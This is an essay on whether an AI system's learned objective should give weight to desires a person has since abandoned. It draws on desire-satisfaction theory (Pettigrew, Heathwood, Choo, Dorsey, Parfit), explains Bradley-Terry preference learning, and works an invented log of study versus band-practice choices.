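# How a Learned Objective Should Weight a Person's Past Desires Against Present Ones

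## What it means to weight an old desire against a new one

People's desires change, sometimes over decades and sometimes within a few weeks. Moral philosophers have long asked whether desires a person no longer has still bear on what is good for her. The question is now also a practical one, because AI systems learn what to aim at from a person's statements and choices. From this record, such a system infers a measure of success, called a learned objective, and then acts on it. A long record will include many things the person no longer wants.

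*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) describes Blandine, who for years wanted to play in a band. She spent hours practising that she would have liked to spend with her school friends. Then the desire left her completely, and she committed herself to particle physics. Two weeks later, friends asked her to join a new band, and on the same day a university offered her a place to study physics. Suppose an assistant has handled Blandine's messages for ten years, and nearly everything it has on file favours the band. Should that file count at all towards accepting the invitation?

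Many people would say no. They might think the file is out of date about what Blandine wants, or they might think it describes her earlier wants quite accurately but that those wants no longer matter.

### Evidence and claim

An old statement can be evidence of what a person wants now. It can also record a claim, meaning that the earlier desire may count towards her good even though she has changed. Hardly anyone disputes that old statements can be evidence. After a year without hearing from Blandine, it is reasonable to assume that she still loves music, because desires of that sort tend to last. But once she has said, sincerely and plainly, that she is finished with music, the old messages are almost no further help in working out what she wants now. A claim, if there is one, remains, because it rests on what she wanted then.

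Pettigrew contrasts desires with beliefs. A person making a decision doesn't need to consider her past beliefs separately, because the information behind them should already have shaped her present ones. He imagines someone who decides on behalf of a group. If she relies on her own beliefs after taking account of everyone else's, no member has a complaint, because they all shared the aim of getting at the truth. But they can complain if she relies only on her own desires. Pettigrew thinks that a person's earlier selves are related to her much as the members are related to the group. The argument depends on the assumption that desires are not a kind of belief. If wanting something were just estimating its real value, a past desire would be an outdated estimate and would matter only as evidence.

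In another of Pettigrew's cases, Roshni is unsure whether to go to university. Her late grandmother wanted her to go, and had put aside her own painting and reading to teach Roshni poetry and mathematics. These sacrifices don't make the grandmother a better judge of whether university is worthwhile, so they don't make her wish stronger evidence. Yet Pettigrew expects his readers to agree that they make it more reasonable for Roshni to heed the wish. If that is right, the wish matters for some reason besides its value as evidence. It is much more contentious whether sacrifices made by a person's own earlier self matter in the same way.

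A single number therefore cannot represent both how well an old message shows what a person wants now and whether the desire in it still has a claim to be satisfied. An engineer can check the first by measuring how well messages of that age predict what people choose today, but no such test can settle the second. A request for lunch made an hour ago is excellent evidence that the person wants lunch, but if she has since lost her appetite, the earlier desire has no claim. Blandine's years of writing about music are now poor evidence of what she wants, yet if any past desire has a claim, hers is a good candidate. A designer who discounts old messages because they predict badly has learned nothing about whether the desires in them still count. Someone who believes they do count should still not assume that Blandine wants to be in a band today.

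### What became of the desire, and what time it was about

A past desire is one that a person once had and no longer has, whether or not she ever got what she wanted. The idea that such a desire might still count comes most naturally from desire-satisfaction theory, which holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that what she wants comes about. Heathwood, in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, traces much of the theory's appeal to the thought that nobody benefits from being given things she doesn't care about at all. Most adherents add that the stronger a desire is, the more it benefits her to have it satisfied and the more it harms her to have it frustrated. In its simple form, the theory does not require her to know that what she wanted has come about or, on the face of it, to still want it.

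Past desires differ in whether and when they come true. Suppose that Blandine at sixteen wanted to play in the school concert, and did. That desire came true while she had it, and no present decision can change that. She also wanted a career in music, and although she has since dropped that wish, her present decision still affects whether it comes true. It will if she joins her friends' band, but it never will if she takes the physics place and stays with it. On the simple theory, she therefore has something to gain by satisfying the old wish and something to lose by frustrating it.

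A desire can be satisfied after it has ceased to exist, because satisfying a desire means that the desired event occurs, and the event can occur late. Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, considers the objection that satisfaction is a relation between a desire and its object, and that a relation needs both of its terms to exist. He finds this unconvincing. People do have desires about what happens later, even if they change their minds. For example, someone may want to give money to Oxfam next year, even if by then she would selfishly prefer to keep it.

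Every desire has a time when the person has it and a time it is about. The philosopher R. M. Hare called a preference "now-for-now" if it concerns the moment at which the person has it, and "now-for-then" if it concerns some other moment. Heathwood gives the example of someone who wants for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday but becomes strongly averse to it as the day approaches. He has the desire in his thirties, but it is about his birthday. Only past desires about the present or the future can be at stake in a decision, so most of what a person has ever wanted is not part of the dispute.

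It seems right that the man should stay on the ground. One explanation is that past desires do not count. Another is that his desire was conditional on its own persistence, meaning that he wanted something later only if he still wanted it then. Once he stops wanting it, the condition fails, and nothing remains to satisfy or frustrate. Derek Parfit, who drew attention to such desires, wrote that his own youthful wish to be a poet carried no such condition. Concurrentism holds that a person benefits only when the desire and the desired state of affairs exist at the same time, so satisfying either wish after the person has lost it brings no benefit, whether or not the wish was conditional. *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight* makes clear that how much weight to give a desire's duration is a separate question from how much to give its timing.

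### From choices to numbers

To compare an old desire with a new one, a system needs a number for each. It can get these from a reward function, which scores each outcome or action by how well it serves the person. Designers cannot observe this function directly, so they estimate it from behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, they infer the reward function that best explains a person's observed behaviour, such as the routes a driver takes through a city. In preference learning, they fit a reward function to records of which of two options a person chose.

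Either way they need an assumption about how rewards turn into choices, because people do not always pick the option that serves them better. A standard one for choices between two options is the Bradley–Terry rule, which takes its name from a 1952 paper by R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry on paired comparisons:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The chance of choosing A is the logistic function of r(A) − r(B), where r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two options. When the rewards are equal, the chance is one half. It rises to about 73 per cent when A's reward is higher by 1 and about 88 per cent when it is higher by 2, but no finite difference makes the choice certain. We can also use the rule to infer the difference in rewards from how often someone chooses each option. If someone picks A eight times in ten, the odds in favour of A are four to one, so A's reward is higher by the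 natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39.

Adding 100 to both rewards changes nothing, because only the difference between them matters. The data can therefore show how far A is ahead of B, but not how much the person cares about either. A woman torn between two things she loves will choose each half the time, and so will a woman idly picking between two things she barely notices. The rule gives both of them a difference of zero.

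### The weighted sum

Existing methods of aligning AI systems with people's wishes generally assume a single reward function that stays the same, as Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out. To drop the assumption, let R(t, x) be the reward that the person's reward function at time t gives to an outcome x. The objective then becomes a weighted sum over times:

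V(x) = Σ w(t) · R(t, x)

The weights w(t) are zero or more and add up to 1. Pettigrew defends an objective of this form that takes the probabilities of outcomes from the person's present beliefs and applies the weights only to what she values at different times.

Several familiar positions can be expressed as choices of weights. Someone who thinks that only present desires matter sets w(t) to 1 for the present and 0 for every other time. Someone who weights 24 months equally gives each month 1/24. To make recent desires count for more, one can multiply the weight by a discount factor between 0 and 1 for each step into the past. With a monthly factor of 0.9, a reward function from a year ago gets about 28 per cent of the weight of the present one. Lowering the factor from 1 to 0 moves the rule from equal weights to counting only the present.

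Recent proposals in AI alignment can be classified in the same way. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a paper on moral judgments that shift over time, lists the options of using the latest preferences, those of an earlier period, or some combination. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) includes a test of whether a person would endorse a whole course of events, judging by the preferences she has at the end, which puts all the weight on her final preferences.

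The weights can also depend on when an event happens. Carroll and colleagues define one objective that judges every step by the person's initial reward function, another that judges every step by her final one, and a "real-time" objective that judges each step by her reward function at that step. The real-time objective gives no weight to desires about the past or future, such as the wish of the man in his thirties about his fortieth birthday.

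Here w(t) is the weight of a claim. The designer weights evidence at an earlier stage, when she estimates R(t, x) from the records. If recent choices are scarce, she may rely heavily on two-year-old ones to estimate what a person wants today, and still give the desires of two years ago no weight in the objective. Discounting is also much easier to defend for evidence, because old records often predict worse than new ones. For claims, Rønnow-Rasmussen distinguishes excluding past preferences altogether from giving them less weight than their strength would warrant, and he objects that the lower weight needs a justification. If the satisfaction of desires as such is good, it is hard to see why a desire's date should reduce its weight.

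The form of the sum is also open to objection. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) warns that adding up a person's "time-slices", the person as she is at each moment, ignores the practical unity that makes her one person. Pettigrew accepts the comparison with a committee and thinks it fits how people talk, as when someone looks back and says she was a different person then. But he finds few rational constraints on the weights and denies that they must be equal, since equal weights could alienate a person from her own decisions. The sum also assumes that a unit of reward means the same at every time, which some philosophers doubt even within a single life. The Bradley–Terry rule provides a common unit only if the person chooses about as erratically in one period as in another. If she was distracted one year and attentive the next, a desire of constant strength would appear as two different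 rewards.

### An invented log

The log below is invented and is tidier than a real one. Each month for 24 months, an assistant records ten choices a woman makes between an evening of study and an evening of band practice.

| Months | Choices recorded | Evening study | Band practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–18 | 180 | 8 in 10 | 2 in 10 |
| 19–24 | 60 | 2 in 10 | 8 in 10 |

By the Bradley–Terry rule, study scores about 1.39 higher than band practice in each of the first eighteen months and about 1.39 lower in each of the last six. The woman also once told the assistant that she wanted to be a doctor, and she has not repeated or retracted the remark.

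Each choice was about the evening on which she made it, so she usually got what she wanted while she still wanted it. The wish to be a doctor is about a time years away. If she has dropped it, it is a past desire that could still be fulfilled, and one remark isn't enough to tell whether she wanted to be a doctor only on the condition that she kept wanting it.

It is also unclear how far the wish to become a doctor and the studying should count separately when the assistant plans the woman's free evening in month 25. Desire theorists usually count only what a person wants for its own sake. In Heathwood's example, a woman wants snow in the mountains only for a skiing trip, so the snow does her no good once she has cancelled the trip. Similarly, if the woman in the log studied only to become a doctor, her eighteen months of choosing to study add no claim beyond that of the wish. If she enjoyed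 the studying, they may add one.

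## The view that only present desires count

Suppose the woman in the log no longer wants to be a doctor. Some desire theorists would say that her old wish can't make anything that happens from now on good for her, however long she had it and however much she cared. They think something benefits a person only if she wants it when it comes. On this view, an evening of study that she wanted at the time was still good for her then.

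Richard Brandt gave an influential example in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) of a six-year-old boy who decides he would like to celebrate his fiftieth birthday with a roller-coaster ride. Brandt thought that people planning for the boy's lifelong good could ignore the wish, and noted that adults ignore their own past desires too. The example is persuasive, but perhaps only because a six-year-old has very little idea what being fifty is like. We could dismiss his wish as ill-informed and still think that some past desires count. The man who spent his thirties wanting to skydive on his fortieth birthday is a better test. Heathwood suspects that he should stay on the ground, however strong or long-held his earlier desire was.

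Brandt was an early advocate of the desire theory, but by 1982 he was calling changes of desire its "fundamental difficulty", since someone may want a thing now that she did not want before and will later wish had never happened. Hare kept the theory but narrowed it. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he counted what a person wants at each time for that same time, and left out what she wants at one time for another. He dealt with the omitted desires by adding a requirement of prudence. A person should always have an overriding preference for satisfying, as far as possible, what she wants now for now and what she will want later for later. If the skydiver meets this requirement, then at thirty-five he already wants, above all, to get at forty whatever he will want at forty. His wish to jump gives way to his later aversion before he feels it, so he loses nothing if we leave the wish out. But this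 argument depends on the requirement. Someone who wants to live by her present ideals even if she later stops caring about them does not meet it, and it isn't obvious that she is being imprudent.

The word "present" is easy to misread here, because it could refer to the time of the decision or the time of the jump. Suppose that at thirty-five the man asks an assistant to pay for a nonrefundable jump at forty. If only his desires at the moment of decision count, the assistant should pay. On Hare's rule, it should try to predict what he will want at forty, and pay only if he is likely to want to jump then. Hare's rule corresponds to Carroll and colleagues' real-time objective. A weighted sum that gives all the weight to today's reward function is different, because that function includes today's wishes about the distant future. Concurrentists follow Hare on this point.

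### Concurrentism, with and without awareness

Heathwood adopted concurrentism in *The Problem of Defective Desires* (2005). In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2019), he is inclined to count desires about later times as well. Forrester, in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* (2023), makes concurrentism stricter by requiring that, while the desire and its object coincide, the person also be aware both that the thing has come about and that she wants it.

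One of Forrester's arguments starts from the usual assumption that satisfying a stronger desire brings a greater benefit. The natural way to make this exact is

b(t) = s(t)

where s(t) is the strength of her desire at time t and b(t) is the benefit she gets at t from its satisfaction. Lacking a desire is the same as having one of strength zero. So if Blandine somehow became a professional musician ten years after losing all interest in music, s(t) would be zero throughout her career, and so would the benefit. To claim that her old wish makes the career good for her while she has it, a theorist would need something besides her attitudes at the time to fix the amount. Desire theorists are reluctant to bring in anything of that kind, because they adopted their theory in order to make a person's good depend on her own attitudes.

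The equation allows that Blandine could have benefited earlier, when she was sixteen and the desire was strong. Forrester objects by describing someone whose desires never match the world while he has them. We can make his abstract case concrete with a man who lives in a city until he is forty and in the country from then on. Until forty he longs to be in the country, and from forty he longs to be in the city. He gets each thing he wants at some point in his life, but never while he wants it. Telling him at thirty that he is already benefiting from his future country life would be little comfort, since he will want to leave it as soon as he has it.

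The man wants to be in the country now, and at thirty he isn't. It is less clear what Forrester can say about a desire for something to happen on a particular date. He concedes that some propositions are true at all times if they are true at any, and "I skydive on my fortieth birthday" seems to be one of them. If a man in his thirties wants this and eventually jumps, then what he wants is already true while he wants it. Concurrentism and the time-of-desire view would then agree that he benefits in his thirties. This is a large concession, since many plans are desires of this kind. Forrester's awareness requirement could still rule out the benefit, because it is doubtful that anyone is aware at thirty-five of what he will do at forty.

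Forrester defends the awareness requirement with an example about a friend's promotion. You want your friend to get it, and she does, but she doesn't tell you. Then the two of you fall out so badly that you stop caring. Much later you find out that she got the promotion while you still wanted her to have it. Forrester thinks that you gained nothing at any point, even though the desire and its object coincided, because you learned of it too late. However, Heathwood notes that some philosophers think a spouse's affair harms a person who never finds out about it. That harm is hard to explain if only what a person is aware of can affect her good.

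### When the benefit falls

These arguments all depend on when a person benefits from the satisfaction of a desire, which Choo (2025), in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, calls the timing question. The answer is easy if she wants a cup of coffee while she is drinking one, but difficult if she has the desire at one time and its object comes about only at another. For example, she may want to have been kind to a schoolmate she has lost touch with, or she may want something to happen in the future and lose the desire before it does. Choo compares six answers for such cases.

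| View | Desire about the past | Desire about the future |
|---|---|---|
| Time-of-desire | Benefit when she has the desire | Benefit when she has the desire |
| Time-of-object | Benefit when the object comes about | Benefit when the object comes about |
| Later-time | Benefit when she has the desire | Benefit when the object comes about |
| Fusion | Benefit at both times taken together | Benefit at both times taken together |
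| No-future time-of-desire | Benefit when she has the desire | No benefit |
| Concurrentism | No benefit | No benefit |

Dorsey and Bruckner defend the time-of-desire view, Lin proposes the later-time view, and Choo holds the no-future time-of-desire view. Purves defends fusion and compares the time of the benefit to the time of a class that meets on Mondays and Fridays. Choo and the concurrentists agree that satisfying a past desire whose object might still come about brings no benefit, but they disagree about desires concerning the past.

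### Helen and Gary

In the first of Choo's two opening cases, Helen loved singing karaoke as a student and sang well, but did not care whether she did. At fifty she takes up singing again, this time seriously, and when she looks at old photographs she wants it to be true that she sang well on those evenings. Choo finds it intuitive that it is good for her if she did, even though she doesn't know whether she did, and that the benefit comes at fifty, since she had no such desire as a student. Singing well might also have brought her other good things at the time, so he compares two possible lives in which she sang well, with the same results at the time. She later wants to have sung well in only one of them, and he judges that she is better off in that one.

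Gary loves Japanese culture at twenty-one and wants to live in Japan, so he joins a Japanese company in the hope that it will send him there. By his late twenties he has lost interest. When he is thirty, the company posts him to Japan for two years. He doesn't mind living there, and it doesn't disrupt his other plans, but he no longer wants to. Choo thinks that living in Japan does nothing in itself for Gary's good. Gary's case is a better test of whether past desires count than the skydiver's, because Gary is indifferent. Someone who gives past desires a little weight could say that the skydiver's dread when his birthday comes outweighs his old wish to jump, but Gary has no present desire that could outweigh his old wish to live in Japan.

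A defender of past desires might reply that Gary wanted to live in Japan only on condition that he would still want to when the time came. Choo answers that not every desire about the future has this condition. He wants to take care of his wife when he is old, whether or not he will want to then. Even if Gary's wish had been unconditional too, Choo thinks the posting would do him no good. And if every desire about the future did have the condition, nobody could satisfy one after losing it, so Choo's conclusion would still follow. The argument relies on readers sharing Choo's intuition about the case where Gary's wish is unconditional, and people who share Parfit's attitude to his own youthful wish to be a poet may not. Choo acknowledges that not everyone he has asked shares his intuitions about both cases.

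He therefore adds two principles. Under Dorsey's *synchronic resonance constraint*, a person benefits at a time only if she has the relevant desire at that time. The idea behind it is that nothing can be good for someone who finds nothing attractive in it. If Gary benefited at thirty, it would be from something that does not attract him. Under Lin's *all-conditions-met principle*, a person receives a benefit at a time only if each of its necessary conditions holds then or has held before. An academic whose application for tenure will succeed next month does not have tenure today. Similarly, Gary does not benefit at twenty-one, because he has the desire but has not yet lived in Japan.

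Together, the principles rule out every time at which Gary could benefit. Dorsey's excludes every moment after he loses the desire, Lin's excludes every moment before he moves, and he lost the desire before he moved. Choo also rejects the suggestion that Gary benefits at no particular time, since the desire and the posting both have dates and it would be odd if the benefit had none. Helen satisfies both principles at fifty, when she has the desire and the singing has already happened. The principles therefore explain why desires about the past and the future are treated so differently, which critics call arbitrary.

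Anyone who thinks past desires count will probably want to reject Lin's principle, or at least Choo's reading of it. Bruckner, for instance, argues that if it is true now that something will happen, a present desire for it can already count as satisfied. Choo replies that by this reasoning, a woman's desire could count as satisfied years before she formed it, if it was already true that she would form it and get what she wanted.

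Concurrentism is also consistent with both principles, so Choo needs other grounds for preferring his own view. He offers Helen's case and an analogy with distance in space. He imagines that his wife, an astronaut, cheats on him on the moon while he is in Singapore. This would be bad for him despite the distance. If a desire and its object can be far apart in space, he sees no reason why they can't be far apart in time. Ben Bradley once used an argument of this kind but now rejects it. People talk about how well someone is doing at a time but not at a place, so he thinks that distance in time may matter even though distance in space does not. Choo answers that the question of when someone benefits is separate from the question of whether distance prevents a benefit. He seems right about that, but the analogy applies equally to Gary, whose desire and posting are also far apart in time, so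 it supports Choo's view only in combination with the two principles.

Helen's case doesn't trouble Forrester much either, because Forrester would say that she gains nothing if she doesn't know how well she sang. To test concurrence separately from awareness, suppose that an old friend plays Helen a recording and she hears that she sang beautifully. She now has the desire and knows that what she wanted happened, but the singing ended about thirty years ago. A concurrentist must still deny that the singing benefits her, but can say that hearing the recording does, since she wants to hear it and is hearing it. That reply is reasonable, but it doesn't quite fit what Helen wants. She wants to have sung well, and a convincing fake would have pleased her just as much even if she had sung badly.

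The disagreement can affect decisions because people will later have desires about what they do today. Heathwood considers a man who refuses to skydive on his fortieth birthday and then strongly regrets it for years. If desires about the past count, it may have been in his interest to force himself to jump, because he would later wish he had. An adviser who accepts Choo's view should therefore try to foresee such regrets, while ignoring the wish the man had in his thirties. A concurrentist can take account of how unpleasant the regret would be, but not of the wish to have jumped.

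### The wishes of the dead and the aim dropped too soon

Most people think that they should carry out a dead person's will and should not take organs from someone who objected to donating them. If only present desires count, the dead gain nothing from this. Forrester regards that as a merit of the view, because a benefit must come at some time and nobody can benefit when she does not exist. Choo agrees that the dead do not benefit, but he suggests that the living have other reasons to respect such wishes, and he mentions Dorsey's proposal that these are reasons of friendship. Heathwood also doubts that people honour these wishes for the benefit of the dead.

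This is a fairly good reply, but it limits what the view can establish. If there are reasons to respect a wish that don't depend on the good of the person who had it, a past desire might deserve respect even if satisfying it would do her no good. The dead are in any case an imperfect comparison for people who have changed. Unlike Gary, who changed his mind about Japan, a woman who died wanting a burial at sea never gave up her wish.

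The view is harder to defend when someone drops a lifelong aim just before it is achieved. Suppose a botanist spends forty years trying to persuade the government to protect a valley. In the last week of her life, ill and exhausted, she stops caring about it, and two days later the government agrees. If she had gone on caring for those two days, the decision would have been one of the best things that ever happened to her. Concurrentism implies that it doesn't benefit her at all. It is difficult to believe that two days of indifference could remove the whole benefit when she had wanted the valley protected for forty years.

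Forrester accepts verdicts of this kind. In one of his examples, an author living under a repressive regime works on a manuscript for years and wants above all to publish it. A friend smuggles it abroad. Before it comes out, the author loses the desire, either because he has moved on to other projects or because the regime has brainwashed him. When he learns of the publication, he is indifferent. Forrester thinks it implausible that the author benefits in either case. Readers may find this easier to accept if the author moved on than if he was brainwashed. Forrester can at least say that the brainwashing deprived the author of a benefit, since he would otherwise have been delighted by the book, but he cannot say that the publication makes up for any of this.

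Choo discusses a related objection, that a desire theory ought to count the satisfaction of desires about the future because we have so many of them. He replies that their number does not settle the matter. If everyone took a drug that made them care little about the present, the few desires they still had about it would matter as much as ever. He adds that a life full of episodes like Gary's, in which things keep arriving after the person has lost interest in them, does not seem high in well-being. The botanist's life is not much like that, since she presumably got many things while she still wanted them, such as a successful survey or a favourable vote. A concurrentist can count all of these, and can therefore say that her life went well, though not that the protection of the valley made it go better.

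Heathwood might also question whether she has really lost the desire. He distinguishes being disposed to pursue something from being genuinely attracted to it, and argues that only the second matters for well-being. A dying woman may be too tired to pursue anything and still find the thought of the protected valley appealing. This is probably true of many people who seem to give up their aims near the end of life. But if she has really stopped caring, defenders of the view have to accept that the government's decision came too late to do her any good.

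*Hidden Desires* (Yu 2022) describes another problem, which affects desire theories in general. They seem to imply that a person should be neutral between satisfying a desire she already has and replacing it with an equally strong one that she then satisfies. Anyone who gives weight to past desires can say that the discarded desire still counts against the exchange, but someone who counts only present desires can't, because the old desire is gone once the exchange is complete. Yu's solution is to have desire theories also take into account people's hidden desires. This could help a concurrentist only if the person keeps those hidden desires after the exchange.

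### The log under this view

An assistant that accepts this view should plan the woman's free evening in month 25 around what she will want that evening. Her sixty choices in months 19–24 are the best guide, and 48 of them were for band practice, so the assistant should plan band practice. Her desires in months 1–18 don't count in themselves. If the assistant gave the reward functions of all 24 months equal weight, study would score about 0.69 higher than band practice, and the assistant would plan study instead.

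The earlier months can still be useful as evidence of what she wants now. At the end of month 19, the assistant had only ten choices since the change, eight of them for band practice, and a 95 per cent confidence interval for how often she preferred band practice ran from about 49 to 94 per cent. Eighteen months of preferring study would then have been a good reason to suspect that the month was unusual. If the assistant had leaned towards study for that reason, it would have been estimating her present desire. It should have stopped relying on the old records once they no longer improved the estimate. From the last sixty choices alone, the interval now runs from about 68 to 88 per cent, and the older records add little.

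Choices may also be a poor guide to the kind of desire that matters. Heathwood describes a smoker who resists intense cravings for a month because he wants to avoid cancer. In the behavioural sense of desire, he does what he most wants all month, yet it is a bad month for him. If the woman had to make herself study in the same way, many of those 144 evenings were not good for her even at the time. The log does not show whether she had to.

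A concurrentist gives her wish to be a doctor no weight if she has dropped it, even if she once wanted to be a doctor regardless of what she would want later. If she still has the wish, becoming a doctor would satisfy it only if she still wanted to be one when she qualified, so the assistant would have to predict her desires years ahead from a single old remark. On Choo's view, the assistant should also consider whether she will one day wish she had spent her evenings studying. That future wish would count in favour of studying in month 25, even if she would rather be at band practice.

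## The view that past desires still count

Anyone who counts only present desires has to say that the botanist gained nothing when the government protected her valley two days after she stopped caring about it. Philosophers who count past desires can say, as most people would want to, that the decision made her life go better. But they have to explain when she benefited, and why a desire she had lost should still matter.

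Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gives the example that probably best supports this view. He imagines that he has worked for fifty years to save Venice and has paid regularly into a fund to preserve it. Throughout, his two strongest desires are that Venice be saved and that he be one of the people who save it. Suppose he dies and a flood then destroys the city. On what he calls the Success Theory, a desire theory that counts only desires about one's own life, the flood is bad for him because his life's work was in vain. Now suppose instead that he lives on but a new passion absorbs him and he stops caring about Venice before the flood. In both versions he has no desire about Venice when the flood comes. If the flood makes his life worse when he died still caring, it is hard to see why losing interest in his last few years should make it harmless to him.

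Parfit is arguing against the theory that each person has most reason to do whatever will best fulfil all of his own desires throughout his life, not arguing that past desires count. A defender of this theory who gives equal weight to desires at every time may have to say that it would be irrational for the man to stop paying into the fund, even though the man has no wish to pay and never will again. If the defender replies that past desires can be ignored because they are past, he admits that it matters when someone has a desire. He then needs some other reason to give a person's future desires the same weight as present ones. This is awkward for anyone who thinks it obviously prudent to save at thirty for what one will want at seventy.

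### From an interval to a gap

In *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being*, Bruckner (2013) argues that when a person gets something she used to want, she benefits at the earlier time when she wanted it. He starts by observing that many desires take time to satisfy. In an invented example, a woman wants to walk across Spain and does so in five weeks. She doesn't walk across Spain at any single moment. If the walk is good for her because she wants it, it seems to be good for her throughout the five weeks.

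But if she gives up in the fourth week, she never gets what she wanted on the third day, so her last few miles affect how well the third day went. Bruckner thinks that if we accept a gap of weeks between a desire and its satisfaction, we have to accept longer gaps too. If someone now wants to be famous and becomes famous only after losing the desire, her fame improves the time when she wanted it.

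Concurrentists will resist the last step. They can agree that the woman benefits for five weeks and point out that throughout those weeks she wanted to be walking. This reply seems reasonable, but it is less clear that Choo can give it, since his argument about Gary relies on the principle that nobody receives a benefit until each of its necessary conditions holds or has held. Finishing the walk is a necessary condition of walking across Spain, and on the third day she has not finished. He could say that the whole benefit comes on the last day, but this would be odd if she mostly wanted the walking itself. He could also say that on the third day she benefits only from satisfying smaller desires, such as reaching the next town.

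Bruckner answers two objections. The first is that his view involves backward causation, and the second, from David Velleman, is that the view is highly counterintuitive even if it doesn't. The first seems easier to answer. A photograph taken in June becomes the last one of two friends together if one of them dies in August, but the death doesn't change what happened in June. Similarly, fame could make it true that a person's earlier desire for it was one she would satisfy. Part of Bruckner's reply to the second objection is that some of the resistance to his view comes from hedonism, the theory that only pleasure and pain affect how well someone is doing. Desire theorists already reject hedonism, so they should not rely on intuitions that depend on it. This is fair, but I doubt that it explains everyone's resistance. A person might think that a partner's affair can harm her even if she never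 discovers it, and still feel that how well March went for her is settled by the end of March.

### Everest

Dorsey (2011), in *Desire-satisfaction and Welfare as Temporal*, also defends the time-of-desire view by asking what makes desire theories attractive. In his example, he wants in January 2010 to climb Mount Everest in 2012. During 2011 he develops an aversion to the idea, but in 2012 circumstances force him to make the climb anyway. The question is when the climb benefits him, if it does.

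He thinks any answer should respect two ideas. One is the resonance constraint, which rules out any benefit to Gary at thirty. The other, which he calls the distance allowance, is that things can be good or bad for someone who never experiences them. A father who wants to be a good parent may be better off because his children succeed, even if he never learns that they did.

The resonance constraint rules out a benefit in 2012, because Dorsey hates the climb then. Concurrentism avoids this problem by denying that the climb benefits him at all. But Dorsey, like Choo, sees no reason why distance in time should matter when distance in space does not. He concludes that something is good for a person at every time she wants it, regardless of when it happens. This keeps Forrester's equation b(t) = s(t), but no longer requires the desired thing to be happening at t. The climb is good for Dorsey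 in 2010 in proportion to how much he wants it then, and bad for him in 2012 in proportion to how much he dislikes it then. The equation also determines how much he benefits, which was difficult to determine for Blandine's unwanted career in music.

The drawback of this view is that how well someone is doing now can depend on what has yet to happen. Ben Bradley objects with the case of Kate, a pianist who practises hard throughout September and gives a spectacular concert at the end of it. We would normally say that she sacrificed some of her well-being early in the month for the concert. But if she wanted the concert to go well all along, its success made early September better for her, and she seems to have sacrificed nothing. Dorsey replies that she did give up things she wanted, such as films and evenings with friends. Early September was worse for her overall if she wanted those things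 more than she wanted a good concert. If she wanted the concert more, he accepts that early September was not worse for her. Kate might protest that the practising was miserable, but he thinks this only shows that she didn't experience the benefit, which desire theories don't require.

Bradley also holds that the value of a period depends only on what happens in it. Dorsey distinguishes what makes a period good from when it is good for someone. If someone wants in 2008 to climb Everest and does so in 2010, then 2010 is a good year because of what happens in it, but it is good for that person in 2008. This is consistent, though people don't ordinarily talk this way.

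### Whether past benefits give us reasons

Dorsey gives more weight to an objection about what people should do. Suppose that yesterday he strongly wanted to play the organ today, but now he would very slightly prefer not to. Say the old desire has an invented strength of 9 and today's aversion a strength of 1. On the time-of-desire view, playing makes yesterday better by 9 and today worse by 1, so it improves his life by 8. If prudence means making one's whole life go as well as possible, he should play, which seems absurd.

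Dorsey points out that this argument assumes something about prudence as well as about well-being. Many people think we should care more about our future than our past. If they are right, prudence might require a person to seek only present and future benefits, in which case yesterday's desire gives him no reason to play. Dorsey supports this with a case about time travel. Suppose he could send a book of knock-knock jokes back to himself at twelve, when he would have found it funnier than he does now. Someone who cares more about the future would keep the book and read it. A hedonist who made that choice could remain a hedonist but would need to revise her account of prudence. Dorsey does not say whether we should favour the future.

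The reply works, but a defender of past desires who accepts it must give up most of what they might have hoped for. Past desires would still affect how well a life has gone, but they would never give the person a reason to do anything, and Dorsey allows that the same limit could apply to benevolence towards others. Bruckner similarly calls his own thesis innocuous once properly understood. An assistant that aimed only at present and future benefits would act as if past desires did not count. For them to affect its decisions, its designer would have to say that it should improve the person's whole life, including the years already over.

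The view would still affect how an assistant handles present desires about the distant future. Brandt's six-year-old now wants to ride a roller coaster at fifty, so arranging the ride would benefit him now if he does take it. Dorsey thinks a wish like this is nearly always conditional on the person still having it when the time comes. Even if it isn't, the father would be unwise to plan the ride, because at fifty his son will probably prefer a detective novel and a glass of bourbon. But if the father somehow knew that his son would be indifferent, Dorsey thinks arranging the ride would make the boy better off and the father would have a reason to do it. That reason would be strange if only present and future benefits matter, because the father would have it while his son was six but could cancel the booking as soon as the boy lost interest.

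### Benefits that come later, or at both times

Lin's later-time view avoids this difficulty by placing the benefit at the later date, so Dorsey's old wish to climb Everest makes the climb good for him in 2012. Lin relies on the principle about necessary conditions, since both the desire and the climb have occurred by 2012. The view also fits the way people talk about Kate, whose work benefits her at the concert. An assistant could act on this view without caring about the past, because the benefit of satisfying an old wish would still be in the future.

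But that benefit would go to a person who no longer wants it, which resonance rules out. In *Asymmetrism and the Magnitudes of Welfare Benefits*, Forcehimes raises another objection to Lin's view, which he calls asymmetrism because it treats desires about the past and the future differently. He argues that the view gives implausible answers about how much a person benefits. An invented comparison shows why the amount is hard to determine. One man used to want to stand on a summit for ten minutes, and another used to want, just as strongly, to live by the sea for thirty years. Both lose the desire before getting what they wanted. If the benefit builds up for as long as the desired thing lasts, the second man gains about 1.6 million times as much as the first from an equally strong desire. If the total depends only on the strength of the old desire, they gain the same amount, and each month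 by the sea does the second man almost no good. We can't tell which answer is right from either man's attitudes when he gets what he once wanted, because by then he no longer wants it.

Purves's fusion view, set out in *Desire satisfaction, death, and time* (2017), places the benefit at the combined time of the desire and its object. Everything that makes the Everest climb good for Dorsey happens within this combined time, so Purves can accept Bradley's principle that the value of a time depends only on what obtains at it. He uses the same idea to explain when death is bad for the person who dies, since a combined time can include both her life and her death. The view leaves open whether 2010 or 2012 went better because of the climb. This need not matter to someone who wants only a lifetime total, but it would matter to an assistant that had to count present and future benefits and ignore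 past ones, because by 2012 half of the combined time is in the past.

### Conditions, tastes and ideals

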